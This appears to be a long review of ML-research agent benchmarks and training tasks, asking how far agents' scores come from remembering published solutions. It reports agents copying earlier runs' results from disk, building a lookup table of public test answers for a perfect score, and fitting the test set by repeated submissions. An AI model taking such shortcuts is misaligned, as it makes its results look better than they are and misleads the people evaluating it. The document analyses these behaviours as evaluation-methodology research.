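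The tasks still contained clues to the published methods. The published method for continual learning refines LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The repository still contained LoRA code, and the task description included advice to use LoRA. The descriptions also reuse the papers' problem statements, which can hint at the solution. In the experience replay description, the goal is a system that can find and "densify" useful experiences, and the published method does this by generating more of them.

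An agent can also find old solutions on the machine it runs on. During early testing, Claude Code searched the disk and copied results left by previous runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed this before the final runs.

### Publication dates and the web filter

GPT-5 has a stated training cutoff of 30 September 2024. The preprints on retrieval and experience replay appeared on 21 and 23 October 2024, the one on continual learning in January 2025, and the other two in June 2025. If the cutoff is right, GPT-5's training data contained none of them. Stated cutoffs are approximate, so the two October papers are more likely than the others to have been included.

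The agents could search the web, so the evaluators also had to keep them from finding the papers. They blocked 160 addresses, including preprints, code repositories, mirror sites and project pages, and filtered search results by date. Their main text gives the filter's date as October 2024, but an appendix gives 31 December 2024. The later date would have let both October preprints through the filter, so only the address block would have kept agents from them. The difference in dates probably mattered little, since the agents rarely searched the literature.

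These precautions protect the GPT-5 results best. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose the papers with the leading models of August 2025 in mind, but they also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Their training data may have included some of the papers. If so, that wasn't enough for either model to beat a baseline on any primary measure.

### The run that beat the published method

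GPT-5's one success came on the time-series task, where the agent has to explain a classifier's predictions from activity-monitoring data. The metric, called CPD, measures how much the classifier's output changes when the data points marked as important are replaced. It has two versions, which replace the points with average values or with zeros:

| Method | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
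| Strongest baseline (Integrated Gradients) | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Published method (TIMING) | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent clearly beat both methods on the first version but lost to both on the second. The reported improvement of 11.5% over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. The run also completed only one of the task's seven sub-tasks.

The agent's method does not look like a remembered copy of TIMING. Both methods build on Integrated Gradients, which moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how much each data point affects the output. TIMING changes the starting point, keeping random segments of the real series so that the inputs along the way are more realistic. The agent instead measured how each data point affects the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, rather than that class's score. It then smoothed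 the results over time and discarded negative contributions.

Both methods distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, but the task description listed the failure to do this as a weakness of earlier work. The paper the task is based on also appeared more than eight months after GPT-5's cutoff.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found no earlier work with the same combination of steps. They note that two similar methods appeared in late 2025 and call this convergent discovery. However, a 2022 conference paper had already proposed explaining a prediction by contrasting it with other classes, and GPT-5 may have learned the idea from that paper or later work. Even if it did, applying a general idea to a new problem is different from remembering that problem's solution.

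It's unclear how often the agent could repeat this success. Its score on the first version of the metric fell from 0.231 to 0.054 during the run, then jumped from 0.126 to 0.589 between the last two recorded attempts. The other two runs on the same task ended at 0.357 and 0.180. Discarding negative contributions also directly suits the metric, so part of the gain may not come from better explanations.

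Earlier work had also found low success rates on research problems. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which takes its tasks from machine-learning research competitions, found that the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human.

### Telling the agent the winning idea

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of each withheld method, without code or settings, to find out whether agents fail because they lack good ideas or because they can't carry them out. An agent that remembers a published strategy is in the same position, because it knows what to build but still has to build it. The experiment therefore also shows how much remembering a strategy might help.

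The agent attempted each task once with the hint. The table gives scores as a fraction of the published method's score. The baseline column is calculated from the paper's results by averaging the ratios for each task's main metrics.

| Task | Baseline | No hint, average of three runs | No hint, best run | With hint, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
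| Materials text | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Experience replay | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

No hinted run beat the baseline, and the details show several ways in which a good idea can fail:

On continual learning, the hint was to split each LoRA update into a direction and a size, and to freeze the old directions. The agent followed the hint closely and reached 78.52% accuracy, below its best run without the hint (80.42%), the baseline (86.75%) and the published method (88.01%). The hinted run spent much of its time on numerical and memory problems and used up its budget after 5 of 10 tasks. If these tasks were the ten stages in which the classifier learns new classes, accuracy over the full sequence would probably have been even lower.

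On materials text, the published method trains a detector for material names and uses it to change how the tokenizer builds words. The agent that was given a hint instead only added chemical terms to the vocabulary. It scored 67.5 and 75.7 on the two main datasets, while separate runs without the hint had reached 83.25 and 82.31. The run with the hint got a better overall score only because it was the only one to complete both datasets.

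On the experience replay task, the agent correctly identified that it should train a model to generate useful experiences. But the store for generated experiences stayed empty throughout the run, so the system learned only from real ones. It earned an average return of 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

The time-series run implemented something close to TIMING and produced complete results on the main dataset, but the grader rejected them because the files were in the wrong folders. The results would have failed even in the right folders, because their scores of 0.311 and 0.524 were below the baseline on both versions of the metric.

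### What a remembered idea is worth

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas is a greater obstacle than finding them. The results support this when success means beating the baseline, but the hint may still have helped. Hinted runs did better than the average run without a hint on three of the five tasks. They averaged 0.53 overall, with the rejected time-series result counted as zero, compared with 0.39 for runs without the hint. Including that result would raise the hinted average to about 0.69.

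Neither comparison is precise. Scores varied widely between runs of the same task, and each task had only one hinted run. Even if all five tasks were equally hard, no successes in five runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

The baselines are also hard to beat. On four of the tasks, the published method beats the baseline by only about 1% to 4%, so an agent that knows the idea must implement it almost as well as its inventors did. Many Kaggle medals allow more room for error, since an imperfect copy of a winning entry may still finish in the top 10%. Remembering a strategy could therefore help an agent win medals but rarely help it beat a baseline in ResearchGym.

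For the same reason, a failure in ResearchGym is poor evidence that the model didn't know the solution. GPT-5 failed even when the solution was in its instructions.

Stronger models may benefit more from remembering an idea. Many of the problems in the hinted runs were ordinary engineering failures, such as incompatible number formats, an archive that the agent couldn't unpack and files saved in the wrong place. A model that fixes these problems would have more time to implement and tune the idea. But a stronger model may also be better at finding a good idea on its own, which would reduce the benefit of remembering one.

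An evaluator could measure this by running each new model many times with and without the hints. For a model trained before the papers appeared, the difference would show how much knowing the idea helps. A later model trained on the papers might perform about as well without the hints as with them. That would suggest that it remembered the ideas, although a model that could find them by itself would also show little difference.

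### Familiar ideas under new names

Garikaparthi and colleagues also compared the methods that agents proposed and found that, within each task, most were small variations on one approach. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier classes. For retrieval, every method adjusted the model to make its matches more confident. Four of five time-series methods were variants of Integrated Gradients, and all three methods for materials text used rules to protect chemical names.

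The agents apparently did not recall the withheld methods. On the continual learning task, for example, no run without the hint split updates into direction and size. This fits the publication dates and suggests that GPT-5 was relying on standard techniques from older papers.

The task materials also pushed agents towards these techniques. They advised using LoRA, which makes the agreement on continual learning much less surprising. In experience replay, four of five methods focused on experiences at "critical decision boundaries", a phrase from the task description. The researchers suggest that the baseline code had a similar influence. The results therefore show that agents explored little, but they don't show how varied the agents' ideas would be with a more neutral starting point.

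An agent's plan may resemble a winning solution simply because the agent followed a clue in the task, which makes remembered strategies harder to detect.

### AIRS-Bench: no starter code, but older results

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) removes the baselines as well. Its 20 tasks cover areas such as question answering, molecular properties and time-series forecasting. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, and has 24 hours to write a solution from scratch. The evaluators compare its score with the best published result they could find, but don't tell the agent that result or the method used to get it.

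Lupidi and colleagues describe the benchmark as "uncontaminated". Withholding starter code prevents that code from influencing the agent, as it may have done in ResearchGym, but the agent can still use what the model learned in training. If anything, an agent with no code to build on must rely more on what it already knows.

The age of the tasks is a greater problem. Lupidi and colleagues looked for results published between 2020 and 2025, starting from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on popular datasets. People have often been writing about these datasets for years. One task uses SVAMP, a set of school math problems from 2021. AIRS-Bench dates the best result to a 2026 journal article, but a preprint of that article appeared in April 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the models tested, has a stated knowledge cutoff in mid-2024, so its training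 data could have included a description of the method.

The agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks, but they did so in only 1.58% of results across 14 combinations of model and scaffold. More than 40% of submissions were invalid. The low scores do not show that the models had not seen the solutions, because GPT-5 also scored poorly when given hints. The successes are equally hard to interpret without checking whether the winning methods resemble published ones.

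### NatureBench: different methods, exact feedback

In *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to science. They began with about 5,500 articles from Nature-family journals and ended with 90 tasks in areas such as protein biology, cell data and physical modelling. They kept a file from a paper's materials only if an agent would need it whatever method the agent used. They also removed the paper's identity from the task and turned off web search.

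They score an agent by its relative gap to the published result:

gap = (agent's score − published score) ÷ |published score|

The sign of the gap is reversed for metrics where lower is better. A gap of zero means the agent matched the published result, and a gap above 0.1 counts as clearly surpassing it. With four hours per task, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, matching or beating the published result on 47.8% of tasks and clearly surpassing it on 17.8%.

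Memory could have contributed to these scores. Of the 90 papers, 56 date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are from 2026, so most of the papers were probably available when developers trained the models.

However, Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with the published ones in 900 runs, which gives more direct evidence about recall. Agents matched the published result in 37.7% of runs that used the same broad type of method as the paper, and in 29.6% of runs that used a different type. The overall rate was 32.2%, which implies that about 62% of the successes used a different type of method. The most common successful approach was to turn the scientific problem into a standard prediction task, which agents did in 45.5% of successful runs. This is strong evidence that recall of the paper's own method doesn't explain most of the successes, though agents could have remembered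 a different solution from a later paper.

Agents could also raise their scores by submitting repeatedly during a run since, unlike agents in MLE-bench, they saw their exact score on the test set each time. GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions on one genomics task, and its 220th scored best. An agent that keeps the best of many attempts may gain partly from fitting the test set, without remembering a solution or finding a generally better method.

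The published method for that genomics task was to train a large model on a great deal of DNA and then adapt it to specific problems. GPT-5.5 instead trained small models from scratch on the data provided, and finished 14% below the published result. Even if it knew the published method, it could hardly have repeated training on that scale in four hours on one graphics processor.

### Giving the agent the whole paper

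While checking their tasks, Wang and colleagues ran a stronger version of the hint experiment. They gave agents the full source paper and told them to reproduce its method faithfully. Counting any score no more than 5% below the published one as a success, the results on the final 90 tasks were:

| Model | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 tasks | 30 tasks |
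| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 tasks | 21 tasks |

Both models did worse with the paper, mainly because the published methods needed longer training and more complicated software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced no result on 29 tasks, compared with one when it could choose its own method.

This agrees with the ResearchGym finding that an agent can know a solution and still be unable to implement it. But it probably underestimates the value of memory, because the instructions required agents to follow the paper. An agent working from memory could use the helpful parts of the method, simplify the rest or choose something easier. A fairer test would give the agent the paper and let it decide whether and how to use it.

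### Malena on NatureBench

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, the study that found no copied code in Malena's work on Kaggle tasks, also tested Malena on 40 NatureBench tasks. The researchers wanted a second benchmark partly because the Kaggle solutions behind MLE-bench are public. The table shows how often each agent's best submission surpassed the published result:

| Model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
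|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Malena again roughly matched or beat more elaborate scaffolds using the same model, so its good results on MLE-bench are unlikely to depend entirely on memories of Kaggle. But the comparison provides little evidence of how much memory helps any of these agents, because all three used the same models and could draw on the same training data.

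The drop from a 62.5% medal rate on MLE-bench to a 21.7% success rate on NatureBench does not measure the effect of memory. Success on NatureBench requires beating a paper's published result, while MLE-bench requires at least a bronze medal. NatureBench is also not a clean control, because its papers are old enough that the models may have seen them in training.

### Hand-made tasks and public code

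An evaluator can avoid published papers by writing new tasks. *RE-Bench* (METR, 2024) has seven hand-made tasks in AI research engineering and compares agents with 71 human attempts. Since the tasks don't come from papers, a model can't have learned their solutions from one. This holds only until someone publishes solutions, and writing good tasks takes much more work than adapting existing ones.

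The *Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) takes its tasks from a public GitHub repository where people post faster ways to train a small language model. A model could have seen the ideas behind these improvements and the exact code for them. The tasks can test whether an agent can reproduce known advances, but success alone can't show that the agent found an advance itself.

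## Agents that are openly given published solutions

Some developers give their agents published solutions. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the score is for. Three research teams found that supplying such material raised their agents' scores. In the most careful of the three experiments, general lessons from other competitions were enough to produce most of the gain. The size of a gain is a poor guide to what the model already remembered, though, because an agent that gains little may already know the material or may be unable to use it.

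### Whether recall is a fault

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta that keeps a population of candidate programs and uses eight copies of a language model to improve or combine the better ones. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, the agent's medal rate with Gemini 3.1 rose from 54.4% after 3 hours to 72.2% after 24 hours and 76.7% after 72 hours.

The researchers warn that this rise may not reflect better research, because each attempt gives the agent another chance to recall a published solution. They conclude that measuring an agent's true research ability will require private benchmarks.

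They then argue on pragmatic grounds that all public material is "fair game", because the aim is to improve on the best existing work, not to reproduce old results in isolation. An agent would start from the winning solutions and technical posts, look for gaps, and try to do better.

Under this second proposal, the baseline would have to be the best published solution rather than a medal, because an agent that has a gold-medal solution can win gold just by running it.

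It would also need a limit on which public material the agent may use. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the recorded best result on 11 of 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, but their manual audit found problems with five of these. On a task about financial reports, the agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, built a lookup table of the test answers and got a perfect score. Those answers were as public as any writeup, but copying them does not improve on earlier methods.

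*AgentGA* keeps the usual rules but treats its scores as the performance of a system that draws on public knowledge, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. On 16 tabular Kaggle competitions, AgentGA beat an average of 71.1% of human teams, compared with 57.6% for AIDE using the same model.

AgentGA and AIDE use the same model, so both could recall the same published solutions. But the paper acknowledges that one system may be better than another at using what the model remembers, and that it did not measure this. The difference could matter here because AgentGA used about a thousand times as many tokens as AIDE, which gave it far more chances to recall a solution.

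AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning tool with no language model, beat 57.9% of teams in the same comparison. It has no memorized writeups to draw on, so any writeups AIDE's model had memorized did not make AIDE perform better than a good conventional tool.

### Whether longer search means more recall

Suppose each independent attempt has a probability p of recalling a winning approach. The chance that at least one of k attempts recalls it is

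1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of recalling a winning approach, the chance that at least one attempt does so is about 10% with 5 attempts and 87% with 100. The agent doesn't have to recognise the approach as the winner, because it can select it by its score on held-out data. However, the same calculation applies if the agent works out a good approach instead of recalling one, so a score that rises with more attempts could come from either.

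Both teams ran a control that helps here. Every attempt started from scratch, and the system kept the best result, so longer search only meant more independent attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this with their full system, using Gemini 3.0 for both. The scores are average positions on the human leaderboard, where 100% is first place:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
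| Fresh starts only | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Building on earlier programs | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Starting again from scratch hardly helped after the first day. *AgentGA* reports a similar result. Tripling the number of agents that started from scratch, from 318 to 960, raised the share of human teams beaten only from 65.8% to 67.3%.

The later gains in the Meta experiment came from building on earlier programs. This is evidence against the idea that extra search mainly gives the model more chances to recall a complete solution. Recall could still explain much of what agents achieve in the first few hours, and a half-finished program might prompt the model to recall the rest of a solution.

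Another result in the Meta paper concerns overfitting, though it is easy to misread as evidence about recall. Earlier agents often got worse during long runs, apparently because they overfitted their validation data, the held-out examples they used to choose between programs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits in advance, hid the validation labels and scored every program outside the agent's control. Performance then kept improving. Choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with data the search had never used.

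They conclude that the earlier decline was caused by noisy evaluation rather than "data memorization", which here means fitting the validation examples during a run. The result doesn't show whether the model saw winning solutions in pretraining, since an agent could take its whole approach from a remembered writeup and still pass this test.

### Which use of the score each argument suits

A company that wants an agent for its own prediction problems cares how well the system works with everything its model has learned. *AgentGA*'s reading suits this purpose if the benchmark resembles the company's problems. The resemblance is imperfect, because the public record may contain a lot about sales forecasting but no winning solution for the company's data. The benchmark score will therefore overestimate how well the agent will do on that data if the score depends on remembered solutions to particular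 competitions.

Recall is a bigger concern when the goal is to find out whether agents can do new research, and the warning from Hambardzumyan and colleagues applies directly to this use. Their "fair game" proposal could also work if the agent has to beat the best published solution, because reproducing that solution would only tie with it. The evaluator would still have to check that the agent hadn't remembered a better solution from somewhere else.

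*AgentGA* interprets the score with a caveat, but the score would still be unsafe as a training reward because training would reinforce recall. Rewarding an agent for matching a winning solution that developers gave it teaches it to copy, so the "fair game" approach makes sense in training only if the agent is rewarded for improving on that solution.

### Posts from before the deadline

*Towards Community-Driven Agents for Machine Learning Engineering* (2025) gives agents the notebooks and forum posts that human competitors could read while a competition was running. Its MLE-Live framework adds 15,733 notebooks and 12,951 discussions to the 75 MLE-bench competitions, along with each one's vote count and its author's Kaggle rank. All of this material dates from before the relevant competition's deadline, so it excludes the posts in which winners later explain their solutions.

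The amount of help varies a lot between competitions. The iceberg competition comes with 160 notebooks and 178 discussions, while the insults competition has 27 discussions and no notebooks.

CoMind, the agent in the same paper, extracts ideas from these posts, combines them into several plans, and writes and tests a program for each. It then adds a report on the results to the shared pool for the next round. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it won medals in 36.0% of the MLE-bench competitions. That was a strong result in 2025, though later agents have won medals at roughly twice that rate without this material.

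CoMind also entered eight live competitions. It placed in the top 7.35% on average and beat the best public notebook in five of them. This is close to the "fair game" test, because CoMind could read the public work and had to improve on it. Remembered solutions can't explain the result, since the competitions were still running. But CoMind relied on code that rivals chose to share, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a problem nobody else was working on.

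One of CoMind's three failures was in a contest to identify the fake text in each pair. Many of the most popular notebooks only combined or reused the outputs of stronger entries, so CoMind could learn little from them. It also had only 10 examples for validation, and its accuracy on them reached 100% within seven hours, so it could no longer tell better programs from worse ones.

### Solutions to other competitions

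An agent can also learn from solutions to competitions other than the one it is attempting. In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge base from 3,237 forum posts with solutions to 455 Kaggle competitions, plus recent research papers. Their agent retrieves papers when it drafts a program and competition tricks when it improves one. To avoid plagiarism, the system filters out solutions to the target competition.

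They tested the agent with and without the knowledge base on 15 MLE-bench competitions, using DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the average share of human competitors that it beat over three runs:

| Difficulty | Without knowledge base | With knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54% | 65% |
| Medium | 21% | 33% |
| Hard | 24% | 26% |
| All | 33% | 41% |

AIDE with the same model beat 36%, so AutoMind outperformed AIDE on this measure only when it had the knowledge base. With 15 competitions and no error bars, the gains at each difficulty level are rough estimates.

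Filtering out the target competition may not be enough, because Kaggle often runs several editions of a competition. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two contests on olympiad mathematics. The second builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. An agent attempting the first contest could therefore get part of the winning solution from that notebook, even if its developers had excluded the first contest by name.

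The benchmark MLE-InsightBench has a stricter rule that a source competition must not be a descendant of the target. A descendant is a competition that the target could have influenced, for example as a later edition or through reuse of its solutions. Earlier editions are allowed, since a person facing the target could have learned from them. Later competitions with no connection to the target are also allowed, although a rule based only on dates would exclude them.

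Jin and colleagues grouped 160 competitions into 12 domains, held out one from each as a target, and used the other 148 as sources. A language model read the winning solutions to the source competitions and turned them into three kinds of written advice: advice on single competitions, advice on whole domains, and 16 general guides to diagnosing and fixing common problems. The agent that builds the advice can follow links in the writeups, so the researchers blocked 1,985 URL patterns that might lead to the targets.

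Web searches during a run, such as MLE-STAR's, have no comparable control. Jin and colleagues report that people raised concerns about such leaks on the MLE-bench leaderboard, which has since paused new submissions.

### What the lessons were worth

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the advice raised the agent's average score from 0.302 to 0.676. It helped on all 12 targets, and on 11 of them the improvement was statistically significant. The paper reports this as a gain of 123.9%, but that figure depends on an unusual scale:

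normalised score = (score − worst run) ÷ (best run − worst run)

The normalised scale is based on the best and worst runs in the experiment itself, so a small absolute improvement can look very large. On a task about matching photographs of the same scene, the raw score rose by two thirds, from 21.1 to 35.2, but the increase on the normalised scale was 681%.

The clearest example of a useful lesson comes from a competition on forecasting electricity use and production in Estonia, where the latest data reach the forecaster two days late. In one run without advice from other competitions, the agent used features that would not yet be available at prediction time. Its average error was 29 in validation but 234 on the real test. In another run, the agent received advice, drawn partly from a contest about small businesses, to use only data that would have been published by the forecast date. Its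 validation error was slightly worse, at 32, but its test error fell to 57. None of the source competitions in that domain involved energy.

The general guides alone raised the average score to 0.611, achieving 83% of the gain from putting all the advice in the agent's instructions. Advice about domains or individual competitions did about as well on its own. An agent can therefore benefit a lot from old writeups without knowing anything about the solution to its current task. If models learn similar lessons from writeups in training, that should be considered skill rather than contamination.

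The exclusion rule covers only the advice, and the model's pretraining data may have included solutions to the targets. This exposure could bias the measured gain from advice in either direction, although Jin and colleagues say that it affects the agent equally with and without the advice. The measured gain would be too small if the model already remembered a solution and so needed the advice less, or too large if the advice helped it recall one.

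### Why a small gain is ambiguous

If supplying writeups hardly improves an agent's score, the model may already have remembered what they contain, or the agent may have been unable to use them. An experiment in *Towards Community-Driven Agents for Machine Learning Engineering* illustrates the problem. On 20 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, the researchers gave AIDE either a popular public notebook or a way to retrieve relevant posts. The table shows the share of human competitors it beat overall and in the four largest groups of tasks:

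| Type of task (number) | AIDE alone | With a notebook | With retrieved posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (8) | 52.5% | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Tabular data (4) | 48.3% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Text classification (3) | 61.0% | 15.7% | 33.8% |
| Text-to-text (2) | 22.8% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| All 20 competitions | 51.2% | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Retrieved posts greatly raised o4-mini's scores on some tasks and greatly lowered them on others. Averaging hides these changes and makes it look as if the model already knew everything in the posts. But its score on text classification fell by almost half, which shouldn't happen if the posts only repeated what it knew, so AIDE probably used some of them badly.

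CoMind's results support the same conclusion. It used the same model, also had access to popular posts, and beat 66.8% of competitors. It did worse when the researchers took the posts away, so the posts evidently contained something useful that the model didn't produce by itself. Some of this help was routine. CoMind's instructions tell it to reuse the parts of public notebooks that load the data and write the submission file, and it produced fewer valid submissions without the posts.

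An agent may also fail to read what it receives. In one version of the MLE-InsightBench experiment, the agent saw short descriptions of most of the advice and could open the full text. It opened the full text in only 19 of 72 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but in all 12 runs with the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol.

GPT-6.1-Sol's gains are also hard to interpret. On the photograph-matching task, the advice raised its score by 9.2 points, compared with 14.1 for DeepSeek. It may have gained less because it already knew more of the advice, or because it was close to the gold-medal threshold without the advice and had less room to improve. On a task that involved predicting YouTube videos' popularity, it gained slightly more than DeepSeek, but neither gain was statistically significant.

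A large gain doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, either. In a 2024 competition to predict which molecules bind to proteins, AutoMind's knowledge base raised its score from 0.19 to 0.39. The agent had retrieved two papers, from 2018 and 2021, and based its design on them. The model, DeepSeek-V3, had probably seen both papers in training, but without the knowledge base the agent built a much simpler network. The retrieved text may have prompted the model to use methods it had already learned.

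An evaluator could test whether an agent gains little from published solutions because it already remembers them or because it can't use them, by giving it the winners' posts for both old competitions and ones newer than the model. If the agent gained much more on the new competitions than on old ones of similar difficulty, it could use the posts, and it probably gained less on the old ones because it already remembered their solutions. If it gained little on either, it probably couldn't use the posts. None of the three teams ran this test, because all of them withheld the winners' posts for the target competition. The hint experiment in ResearchGym did reveal the missing methods, but its agent still failed to beat the baselines, so the effect of memory may stay hidden until agents get better at carrying out ideas.

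## Training tasks built so that memory does not help

Developers also train agents on tasks with fixed baselines, often by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in its best attempts. If recalling a published solution is the easiest way to beat the baseline, the agent learns to rely on recall.

One remedy is to train agents on newly built tasks, which have no published solutions. Another is to train them on real competitions but keep the test competitions out of the training set. Both have raised scores on public benchmarks, but recalling published solutions also raises those scores, so the gains don't show that the agents became better at research.

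### How a reward can favour recall

In an invented example, an agent can approach a task by recall or by research. With recall it wins 60% of public tasks and no fresh ones, and with research it wins 20% of each. At first the agent uses each approach half the time, so it wins 40% of public tasks and 10% of fresh ones.

GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. On public tasks, attempts that use recall score 20 points above the average and attempts that use research score 20 points below it, so training makes recall more common. On fresh tasks, research attempts score 10 points above the average and recall attempts score 10 points below it, so training makes research more common.

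| | Public score | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% |
| After a complete shift to recall | 60% | 0% |
| After a complete shift to research | 20% | 20% |

A developer who compared the two trained agents on a public benchmark would choose the one that can't solve anything new.

Adding a few fresh tasks to the training set wouldn't fix this. If a share f of the training tasks is fresh, an agent succeeds on 60 × (1 − f)% of all the tasks by recall and 20% by research, so research is rewarded more only when f is more than two thirds. The contrast is weaker in real training, because training can also make the agent better at research and most attempts probably mix the two approaches.

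### The synthetic sandbox

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 848 training tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions. They wanted tasks that run quickly, because reinforcement learning needs thousands of runs of an agent's programs. A program took 196 seconds on average to run on the original competitions and 14 seconds on the new tasks. The new tasks also have no published solutions.

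Language models do all the work of building a task:

1. One model reduces a competition to its abstract structure. Its instructions tell it to ignore the story, so a column of ages becomes a positive, right-skewed variable. A contest on identifying animals in photographs becomes an image problem with 23 classes, some of them very rare.
2. The model thinks of new scenarios that would produce data with this structure, and adds noise to make the problem harder. The animal contest becomes a task on classifying road damage from a moving vehicle, with motion blur.
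3. It writes a hidden rule that connects the data to the labels, and a second model writes a program that generates the data. For the road task, the program draws road surfaces, adds cracks and potholes, and sets the labels from measurements such as contrast. Each task has only 50 to 200 examples. The animal contest had 196,157 training images, and the road task has 147 images in total.
4. The same program runs simple methods on the data to set the medal thresholds. The instructions suggest a random forest's score for silver and linear regression's for bronze.
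5. Two more models write the grader and a task description in the style of the original.
6. The system runs each program, sends errors back for repair and discards tasks whose thresholds are in the wrong order. Of 1,200 tasks, 912 survived, and Zhou and colleagues kept 64 of these for validation.

Remembering the winning entry to the animal contest would hardly help with the road task, because the images, labels and amount of data all differ. The reward therefore can't directly reinforce memory of a particular published solution, although general knowledge about image classification still helps.

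Zhou and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on these tasks and tested them on the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench, none of which had been a source for the tasks. They tested the models with three scaffolds: ReAct, the simple loop of reasoning and running code used in training, and two similar search scaffolds, AIDE and AIRA.

| Model | Scaffold | Medals before training | Medals after training |
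|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| 14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| 14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| 14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| 30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| 30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| 30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

The paper reports some of these gains as large percentages, but each amounts to at most three competitions. Total medals rose from 25 to 37 in 154 attempts, and no combination did worse. This is reasonable evidence of improvement, though every row uses the same 22 competitions.

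The models were also tested on 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, another collection of Kaggle competitions. With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, the 30B model's average leaderboard position rose from 29.1% to 38.6%, where 100% is first place. A little over half of this gain came from producing more valid submissions. With AIDE, the 14B model hardly improved.

All these test competitions are public, so the results don't show whether the agent got better at research or at carrying out ideas it remembered. The ReAct instructions assume the task description contains the competition's name. They also tell the agent to grade its submission and keep refining it, which MLE-bench normally doesn't allow, so some of the ReAct medals may come from tuning to the test set.

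For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the same models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original competitions. With ReAct, the two smaller models gained no medals and the largest gained two. On MLE-Dojo, the 30B model's position fell from 29.1% to 7.3% with the benchmark's own scaffold. But this comparison changes the training method as well as the tasks, so it doesn't show that synthetic tasks are better than real ones.

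### New tasks around old datasets

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, built new tasks around real data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets. GPT-5 listed 1,000 research topics and proposed a task, a metric and a dataset for each. A search for the closest real dataset to each proposal ruled out 86 topics. For each remaining task, GPT-5 wrote a grading script and a starting program, whose score served as the baseline. It then attempted the task and repaired or rewrote the files if something broke. This left 555 working tasks.

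GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. It beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks, sometimes on 185 and never on 195. Cai and colleagues filtered about 34,000 of these runs down to 17,000 and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. Of the filters they tested, keeping only the runs that beat the baseline worked best.

This is imitation, not reinforcement learning, but such a filter has an effect similar to a reward. In the invented example above, 100 runs on public tasks would include 30 successes by recall and 10 by research. If a model were trained only on the successes, three quarters of its training examples would show recall.

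Memory could help more on these tasks than in the synthetic sandbox. Nobody has published a way to beat the exact baseline that GPT-5 wrote, but people have written about many of the datasets for years. The prompt for proposing tasks includes CIFAR-10 images and IMDb film reviews as example datasets. A model that remembers a standard recipe for either could probably beat a simple baseline without doing much research.

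CIFAR-10 and IMDb are also test tasks. Cai and colleagues checked for overlap with their two main benchmarks, MLGym and MLAgentBench, by comparing task names and descriptions. They found no shared eight-word sequences, and only 6 of the 555 training tasks had a similarity above 0.6 to any test task. But this check could miss a training task that uses the same data as a test task and describes it differently, such as a task on mislabelled images that uses CIFAR-10.

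The trained models did better on average at every size:

| Model | MLGym, before | MLGym, after | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8B | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14B | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

Much of the improvement came from producing a valid result more often, a useful skill that has little to do with remembering solutions. On MLGym, the 8B model did so in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 of 39 afterwards. On MLAgentBench, however, CIFAR-10 and IMDb accounted for about 70% of the trained 14B model's score, and these two datasets are the most likely to have been in its training data.

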